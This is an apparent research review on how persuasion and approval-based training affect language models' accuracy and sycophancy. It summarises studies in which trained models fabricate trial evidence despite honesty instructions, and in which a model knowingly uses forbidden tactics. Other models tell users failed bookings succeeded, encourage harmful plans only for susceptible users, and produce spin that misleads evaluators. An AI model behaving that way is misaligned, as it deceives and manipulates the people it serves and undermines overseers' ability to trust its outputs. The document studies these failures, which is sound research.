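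Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen models to play a prosecutor in trials, with a prompt that told the prosecutor, "Be honest about what you present." After 100 training steps against a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller model raised this probability to 96% on average, compared with 59% before training. It also fabricated more than six claims per trial instead of about one. Both models invented more when they played a seller arranging a house viewing or a nutritionist giving advice, although their training included only the trials.

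Wei and colleagues also come close to measuring the covariance condition directly. They collected 8,800 exchanges using various prompts, then compared arguments within the same trial so that strong cases didn't distort the result. Arguments that contained false information or misrepresented the evidence tended to move the juror further. These tactics were among those most strongly associated with success, but logical appeals were associated with success too. Training rewarded both alike and increased the fabrications.

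More detailed instructions gave little protection. Listing every forbidden tactic in the prompt reduced the untrained models' use of them by 6% to 14%, but much of this reduction disappeared during training. The models sometimes noted in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before using it. In other cases, they invented evidence and seemed not to recognise it as invented. With more training, they became worse at recognising fabricated claims, even though the fabrications became more obvious.

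Lying is unusually effective in this setting because there is no defence lawyer, the juror can't consult the record, and the juror is told to update on the evidence presented. An assistant or a texting bot talking to one person in private is in much the same position as this prosecutor. The same Qwen model was both the juror and the grader, so an error common to both roles could affect the reward and the count of fabrications.

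Shorter training can have little effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, deception rose by 2 points in models rewarded for business success and fell by 2 points in models rewarded for honesty, and neither change was statistically clear. This fits the prediction that more optimization does more damage, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the result to the number of steps alone.

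A model can also adapt without any change to its parameters. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six leading models bid for contracts from a client played by GPT-4o. Each model reviewed its bid and then rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%. The share of its turns that contained deception also rose, from 64% to 78%, though nobody had told the models to deceive. GPT-5 had already deceived the client at least once in 94% of bids, so most of the improvement probably came from better salesmanship. When Ying and colleagues told the models to pursue honest strategies, two of them deceived in fewer turns but made more false claims in each bid.

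Training signals from simulated listeners are also becoming more precise. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that uses the listener model's internal state to measure how its beliefs change after every turn. With this method, the share of listeners who were fully persuaded was 16.7 percentage points higher than with the best method that rewarded only the final outcome. If a developer used such a signal to train a model on a gullible listener, the model would probably start fabricating claims sooner.

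### How well simulated audiences match real ones

All these models learned what persuades another language model. El and Zou tested whether the training also made pitches more persuasive to people by showing 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% win rate among simulated customers.

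El and Zou calculate z = 3.78 by treating all 925 choices as independent, but about 19 people judged each pair of pitches, and one badly written pitch would affect all of their choices. If the share preferring the trained model typically varied by 20 points from one product to another, z would fall to about 1.9. The test covered only sales, so it can't show that real voters would prefer the trained speeches. It also doesn't show that people reward deception. This version of Llama misrepresented about 27 of 1,024 products, compared with 23 before training, so nearly all the pitches that people preferred probably contained no misrepresentation.

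Evidence on simulated voters is mixed. In the best-known favourable result, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Study. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that the simulated and real answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. But a model can correctly predict how a churchgoing farmer will vote and still fail to predict which of two speeches would change the farmer's mind.

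*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) explains that Bisbee and colleagues later showed that simulated answers can match some overall survey results but differ in how much people vary and in how one answer relates to another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulated samples had the right averages but the wrong marginal effects, meaning how much an answer changes when one characteristic changes. Message testing depends on measuring changes of this kind, so matching averages are weak evidence that simulated voters are suitable for it.

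Comparing how messages affect simulated and real people is a more relevant check. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulations, covers work that did this for message framing. El and Zou cite a larger test by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), who asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85.

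That impressive correlation comes from experiments on many subjects, whose effects probably differ far more than those of two ads for the same candidate. Suppose the true effects in the 70 experiments had a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.85 would imply a typical prediction error of about 3 points. The effects of campaign ads in the lesser races of 2020 had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. If the prediction errors were equally large for those ads, the correlation would fall to about 0.16. A simulated audience could therefore be good at predicting which experiments have larger effects and still be nearly useless for choosing between two drafts.

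Simulated audiences may also be biased toward particular kinds of message. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models partisan personas made their endorsements of real political messages more polarised, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques. If simulated partisans overreact to such rhetoric, some of the populism in El and Zou's speeches may be an adaptation to GPT-4o-mini's exaggerated version of how voters react.

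When a model is trained on the choices of simulated voters, their reactions to false claims matter most. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara used profiles from three online surveys to test whether simulated respondents believe and share misinformation as the real ones do. The simulations gave too much weight to people's attitudes and too little to their social networks. A simulated voter might therefore accept a false claim because it suits the persona's politics, when the real voter would have heard from a friend that it was wrong.

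El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. The fact-check experiments give this idea only limited support, since voters who learned that a politician's claim was false mostly kept supporting the politician.

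## Selecting chatbot replies for the belief change they produce in people

Researchers can avoid the weaknesses of simulated voters by learning from real people, if they can recruit enough of them. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how conversations with chatbots changed the opinions of adults in the UK, trained a reward model on the results, and used it to choose what chatbots said to later participants. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. The Swayable archive contains measured effects but no such accuracy judgements.

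### Measuring persuasion and accuracy

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and had 76,977 participants, counting some people more than once. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated the policy again. The policies covered 707 issues, such as whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The models were told to persuade the participant without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about non-political topics, such as cats or office work.

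The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, many times that of a campaign ad in a survey experiment. Conversation explains only part of the gap, since a single 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. Another part is probably that people hold less firm views on most policies than on well-known candidates. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

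To check accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the factual claims in each message, then used a version with web search to rate each claim from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. But rating each claim separately misses most spin, such as that in the mayor's leaflet about new clinics.

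### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

To build the reward model, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so a four-turn conversation gave four training examples. They trained the model to predict, from each partial conversation, how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end. As secondary tasks, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation, but none of the training targets concerned accuracy.

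In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies each time a participant sent a message. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n selection. Over a typical conversation of seven turns, the reward model would pick seven replies out of at least 84.

The researchers compared this with supervised fine-tuning. They took the quarter of conversations that had changed people's opinions most, given their starting opinions and backgrounds, and trained models to imitate about 9,000 of them. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning is similar, but uses simulated votes instead of measured changes of opinion.

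The second experiment tested two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, using each method alone, both methods together, and neither method. With neither method, the models moved opinions by 7.3 points, and about three-quarters of their claims were accurate.

| Effect on the Llama models | Reward-model selection | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | +2.32 points | +0.26 points (not significant) |
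| Share of claims that were accurate | −2.22 points | +4.89 points |
| Claims per conversation | +1.15 | +0.42 |

Selecting replies for belief change made the models almost a third more persuasive and raised the share of their claims that were inaccurate from about 25% to 27%. The odds of an inaccurate claim rose by a factor of about 1.1, compared with 1.3 in the earlier worked example. The researchers could detect this increase because they had fact-checked about 14,600 conversations with these models.

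The loss might have been larger if the reward model had selected among replies with different styles of argument. Each chatbot was instructed to use a particular persuasion strategy, so all its candidate replies followed the same one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this left the reward model with less variation to select from.

Fine-tuning probably improved accuracy because of the examples' source. GPT-4o had generated the replies in roughly three-quarters of the conversations in the pool, and about 85% of its claims in the first experiment were accurate, a higher share than for either Llama model. The Llama models may have become more accurate by imitating it. If so, the result shows the value of imitating an accurate model but provides little evidence about whether persuasive conversations tend to be accurate.

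The two methods can also offset each other's effects on accuracy. If their effects are additive, a Llama model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive and 2.7 points more accurate than one with neither. A developer who compared only those two versions would conclude that persuasion training had improved accuracy, even though the fine-tuned model would have been more accurate without selection.

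Selection had less effect on models that their developers had already trained extensively. In the third experiment, choosing among 20 replies from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 raised persuasion by 0.80 points. The accurate share of claims fell by 0.30 points, which could easily be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are too similar for selection to make much difference. These models may still face the same trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. If they lost accuracy at the same rate as the Llama models, a 0.80-point gain in persuasion would lower accuracy by about 0.77 points, which is well within the margin of error.

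### Information density

The researchers also gave each model one of eight prompts, including one that told it to tell stories, one to appeal to the participant's moral values and one to argue like a professional advocate. The information prompt, which told the model to lead with facts and evidence, especially any the participant was unlikely to know, was the most effective. It was 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic prompt telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling did no better than the basic prompt, and moral appeals did worse.

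Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. They estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, models made about 12 claims per conversation whether they argued like advocates or stressed what other people believed. Arguing like an advocate did 1.2 points better than the basic prompt. Stressing other people's beliefs did 0.9 points worse, even though the basic prompt produced only about four claims.

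Models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. The table compares the information prompt with the average of the other seven prompts in the third experiment.

| Model | Persuasive effect, other prompts → information prompt | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 points | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 points | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% |
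| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 points | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 points | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% |

People can hear more accurate claims even as accurate claims' share of the total falls. For the March version of GPT-4o, the information prompt raised the number of accurate claims per conversation from about 7 to 17, and the number of inaccurate ones from about 2 to 10. Participants had only their existing knowledge to tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

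The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and differ in how OpenAI trained them after initial text prediction. Across the third experiment, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. In a comparison without reward-model selection, its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower, a far larger drop than reward-model selection caused in the Llama models. But OpenAI hasn't published the details of that training, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the drop came from rewarding users' approval.

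Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far someone might shift opinions by combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training method and use of personal information. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, or nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

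*How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the study by AISI, the UK government institute that helped run it, suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may make more mistakes because it runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material. The figures for GPT-4o and Grok-3 fit this explanation, although being told to pack in evidence could also make a model less careful about accuracy.

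### Information density in newer models

Later experiments give this explanation mixed support. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders. The models beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When the researchers made the models reply as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and the models became 4.2 points less persuasive. They then only tied with debaters who had practised against them.

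Shorter and slower replies contained fewer claims, but participants also enjoyed those conversations less and felt less understood. Their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned, however, fell nearly twice as much. Among the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But 13 averages can't separate the effect of claims from that of other differences between the groups, such as those between champion debaters and random members of the public.

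When the researchers questioned participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The reward model in the 2025 experiments learned from opinions that people gave straight after talking to a chatbot. Rewarding lasting change might favour different replies, but the data would be much slower and more expensive to collect.

The main evidence against relying on information density comes from Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They gave four models the same information prompt in an experiment with 12,988 participants on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. For GPT-4.1 it did clearly worse, raising support for the chatbot's side by 12.7 points instead of 17.1. For Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini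 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, it did better by one or two points at most, which could be due to chance.

Newer models may supply plenty of facts without being asked, in which case the prompt would change little, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive. Chen and colleagues tested only two issues in that experiment, compared with 707 in the earlier ones, so the result may depend on the subject. Still, a developer can't assume that a more persuasive model will always make more claims, or that persuasion training will always reduce accuracy by making the model produce more of them.

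### Whether false claims persuade more than true ones

Selecting replies for belief change would directly favour false claims if they changed people's beliefs more than true ones did. Hackenburg and colleagues find more support for another explanation, that inaccuracy is a byproduct of whatever makes the models persuasive. In one condition, they told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever a fabrication might work better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, though that fall could be due to chance.

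This evidence is weaker than it appears because the instruction to fabricate barely changed the model's behaviour. Conversations under the information prompt in that experiment averaged about nine claims, so a 2.5-point rise in the inaccurate share means about one extra false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if false claims were several times as persuasive as true ones, a change this small might not have had a detectable effect.

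The other evidence comes from comparing all the conditions within each experiment. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with a 0.31-point increase in persuasion, compared with only 0.01 for each additional inaccurate claim. When the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, they found no advantage for false claims in any of the experiments. Under the information prompt, for example, Grok-3 made about as many accurate claims as GPT-4.5 and three times as many inaccurate ones, yet it was less persuasive. Grok-3 may have been a worse persuader for other reasons.

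In the 2026 experiments, by contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones did. The two studies' results may differ because they used different models, or because comparisons between conditions can't isolate the effect of a single claim. Neither study found that false claims persuade people more. False arguments did do better in the simulated Old Bailey trials. The difference may be that people can reject a claim that contradicts what they know.

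People don't seem to notice inaccurate claims very often. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A developer who asked these participants to rate honesty would therefore have learned almost nothing about accuracy.

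### Arguing for a false conclusion

Most of the policies in these experiments had reasonable arguments on both sides, so a model could find true claims to support either side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories, where one side is usually wrong. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false.

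The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and permission to lie. It raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results. The largest changes in belief, however, were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points toward the model's side in 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

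In the same experiment, participants' ratings and their belief change gave different feedback on the same conversations. Participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8) and more informative than the arguments against them, and they found the model arguing for the theories more collaborative. However, 26.5% of that model's claims were clearly false, compared with 11.8% when it argued against the theories. A developer who selected for high ratings would therefore have chosen the less accurate model, while average belief change gave little reason to prefer either.

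Costello and colleagues suggest that people preferred the model that affirmed something they already found partly credible. Such affirmation is close to sycophancy. Training on belief change discourages sycophancy to some extent, because it doesn't reward a model for leaving people's opinions where they were. It also rewards tailored arguments very little, since giving models information about a participant's views and background added only 0.43 points of persuasion in the 2025 experiments. Such training should therefore push a model toward spin more than toward sycophancy.

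In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues tested a simple safeguard by telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments and to optimize for both accuracy and persuasion. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, this instruction cut the share of clearly false claims from 22.8% to 5.9% and the increase in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories still reduced belief by 11 points, about as much as before.

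Conversations contained about 12 or 13 substantive claims in all three experiments, so information density can't explain why the case for conspiracy theories became so much weaker. True claims probably give a false theory less support, though the model may also have argued for it less forcefully. Lying may add a great deal only when a model lacks enough true material, which could explain why fabricating evidence about policy didn't increase persuasion.

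### Models that argued for election candidates

Persuading people about candidates is closer to what campaigns usually do. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

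The conversations about US candidates moved support by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effects on the Massachusetts measure reached double figures, which fits the idea that voters are easier to persuade when their views are less settled. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality. Of the 27 strategies the researchers looked for, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion.

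The models had instructions to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But in every country studied, and across different language models, those supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. This difference appeared even though nobody had selected the models for their effect on voters.

Vargiu and Nai attribute the difference in accuracy between the two sides to imbalances in what the models "know". A model that learned more false statements from text supporting one side would repeat more of them when arguing for that side. It might also have fewer reliable facts for that side and run out of them sooner, as in AISI's explanation. Alternatively, the fact-checking may have been harsher on one side. Costello and colleagues cite Lin's study as evidence that an AI fact-checker agrees well with human ones,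 but good overall agreement doesn't rule out harsher treatment of one party.

If the difference is real, the same training could do unequal damage. Suppose a campaign on each side selects chatbot replies for persuasion, using the same reward and without asking for false claims, and both models end up making ten more claims per conversation. If 10% of one model's extra claims are false and 25% of the other's are, the first model adds an average of one false claim per conversation and the second adds an average of 2.5.

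### What an accuracy score would add to the reward

Rewarding a chatbot for changing people's beliefs can lower its accuracy even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. Suppose the chatbot writes three candidate replies about a new tax, and each claim, true or false, shifts the reader's belief by 0.3 points.

| Reply | Accurate claims | False claims | Predicted persuasion | Score after subtracting 0.5 per false claim |
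|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A reward model that predicts only persuasion ranks reply B highest because it contains the most claims. With the penalty, the highest-ranked reply is C, which has the same accurate claims without the false ones. Reply C is 0.6 points less persuasive than B if false claims persuade as well as true ones, and equally persuasive if they don't persuade at all. But the penalty works only if the chatbot sometimes writes replies like C, because B still scores higher than A.

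The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 experiments contained nearly seven false claims and moved opinions by 15.9 points. Removing those claims would reduce that shift by about 2 points at the average rate of 0.30 points per claim, or by less than 0.1 points at the rate of 0.01 estimated for inaccurate claims in the third experiment. Replacing them with true claims might recover some of the loss. These estimates are rough because the rates come from comparisons between whole conversations, and nobody tested the effect of removing individual claims.

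None of these experiments rewarded a model for both accuracy and persuasion. The closest was a prompt that told GPT-4o to optimize for both, which worked well, but GPT-4o hadn't been trained to persuade. The models trained to win over a simulated juror were also instructed to be honest, and they fabricated more as training went on. Including accuracy in the reward would reinforce following that instruction during training.

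How the reward measures accuracy also matters. If it used the share of claims that are accurate, a model could offset a false claim by adding trivial true ones. A penalty for each false claim would remove that incentive. Under either measure, a model could still list twenty true points in favour of a policy and omit the one serious objection. A reward for persuasion and claim-by-claim accuracy could encourage this, since longer lists tend to persuade more.

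## Training assistants on the judgements of raters and users

Companies mostly train assistants to write replies that people like, rather than to win people over to one side of an argument. But people can like a reply for reasons that make it worse. Suppose the user whose cousin owns a restaurant adds that most new restaurants turn a profit within a month. An assistant that agrees is endorsing a false belief. An assistant that praises the user's "real nose for business" is flattering them. An assistant that truthfully praises the location and the chef but leaves out that the cousin's last restaurant went bankrupt is using spin. Researchers often count agreement and flattery together as sycophancy and don't measure spin, although training can increase one of these faults while reducing another.

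Flattery is the hardest to define, because kindness isn't a fault. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has revealed a belief, preference or self-image, the reply moves toward it, and the reply is less sound as a result. Under this definition, praising the user's generosity would be harmless if the reply then warned about the money, but sycophantic if the praise replaced the warning. Several widely used measures are cruder and count the praise as sycophantic in both cases.

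### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

Three early studies provided evidence against using approval as a training signal, all using models that developers have since replaced. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also deferred to users on facts, and their accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

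Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters had encouraged this, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply they chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

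The researchers also compared replies to 266 misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored an endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The comparison favoured the endorsements, because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts under another reward model. The results are therefore evidence of what strong optimization could find, but only weak evidence about typical replies.

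Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection from up to 32 drafts made an older Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to flatter. The two procedures used drafts from different models, and under the covariance condition the same reward can have opposite effects on different sets of drafts. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that raters' choices weren't the only cause.

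*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes models more correct or only more convincing. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model built from untimed human judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. 35 paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing two very simple tests, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

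| Task and training signal | Change in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

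Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Evaluators of the model trained on untimed judgements did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task offered just two options, so evaluators saw the same wrong answer both times, and only the argument for it had changed. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence, and their programs became harder to read. The evaluators had stated no opinion for a model to agree with, so training on approval produced spin here, some of it containing false statements.

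The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators therefore had little chance to use the passages they were given. One of the reward models was trained on the judgements of people who had no time limit, but training against it still misled the evaluators, perhaps because it reproduced those judgements imperfectly.

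In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied feedback from users, which costs a company nothing. They repeatedly trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, and it developed different faults in different settings. It agreed with even the most extreme political opinions that users voiced. It encouraged users who wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, and left out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful. It also learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error.

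In the therapy-style conversations about harmful plans, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, with profiles implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer checking a random sample of conversations would see almost nothing wrong, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change.

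Williams and colleagues scripted their users' susceptibility, so their experiment can't show how many real users would reward such replies. They also concede that one setting was unrealistic, because users had a good experience after taking the harmful step and rated the chatbot more highly.

### A re-audit of raters' choices

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) re-examined HH-RLHF with this distinction in mind, along with Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries choose among four replies. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored how agreeable each reply was. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share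 in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

People's preference for agreement was mild. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this agreement was deserved, since the preference was stronger than average when the user made a valid factual claim. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn to be sycophantic because raters like agreement.

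The results for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena are a worrying exception. If ties were as common there as in the rest of the dataset, the more agreeable reply won about 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Chatbot Arena's users judge replies to their own prompts, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about judges who may share the mistaken belief. But the two replies usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also write better.

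Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on a dataset in which most agreement is deserved may still learn a general association between agreement and reward, and then agree with users who are wrong. They didn't train a model on the three datasets to test this.

They trained models on the judgements of another language model, a common substitute for human raters. They picked 20 attractive-sounding values likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, and had Claude write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model to satisfy the criteria and another to satisfy criteria for the opposite value.

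After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, as the theory of selection predicts. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The danger therefore seems to come from particular grading criteria, which a developer can read before training starts.

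A model can also adapt to a user without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Assistants that store user profiles have the kind of information that Williams and colleagues' model used to identify susceptible users.

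### Which training stage causes sycophancy

To learn when sycophancy appears in training, researchers need the intermediate versions of a model, which most developers don't release. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three families of open models whose developers do release them. These were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The table shows each family from the base model, which has learned only to predict text, through supervised fine-tuning to preference training.

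| Sycophantic behaviour (% of replies) | SmolLM3: base → fine-tuned → preference-trained | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating users, avoiding direct guidance or accepting their framing | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

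In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by an average of 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly arises in initial training on text and in fine-tuning, and that preference training has a secondary and inconsistent effect.

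The 92% figure understates the contribution of preference training in some cases. It comes from Tülu 3, which agreed with users' opinions 72.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 84.8% after it, and 92.0% after preference training. Preference training therefore accounted for over a third of the rise and doubled the odds that the model would side with the user.

The combined scores for validation, indirectness and framing also leave out some large changes. Yang and colleagues tested the models on Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other readers to be in the wrong. After preference training, OLMo 3 avoided giving these people direct guidance 18 points more often, and Tülu 3 16 points more often. OLMo 3 also accepted their framing 17 points less often.

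Fine-tuning made models more likely to side with users' opinions and to validate them, but less likely than the base models to abandon a correct answer. Part of that improvement may be an artefact of the base models' prompt, which ended with "Revised Answer:" and so implied that the answer should change.

Training on approval does not easily explain all of OLMo 3's sycophancy. During the final stage of training, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model's agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points, far more than during preference training. If this stage rewarded only checkable correctness, as its name implies, a model can become more sycophantic without anyone rewarding it for being agreeable.

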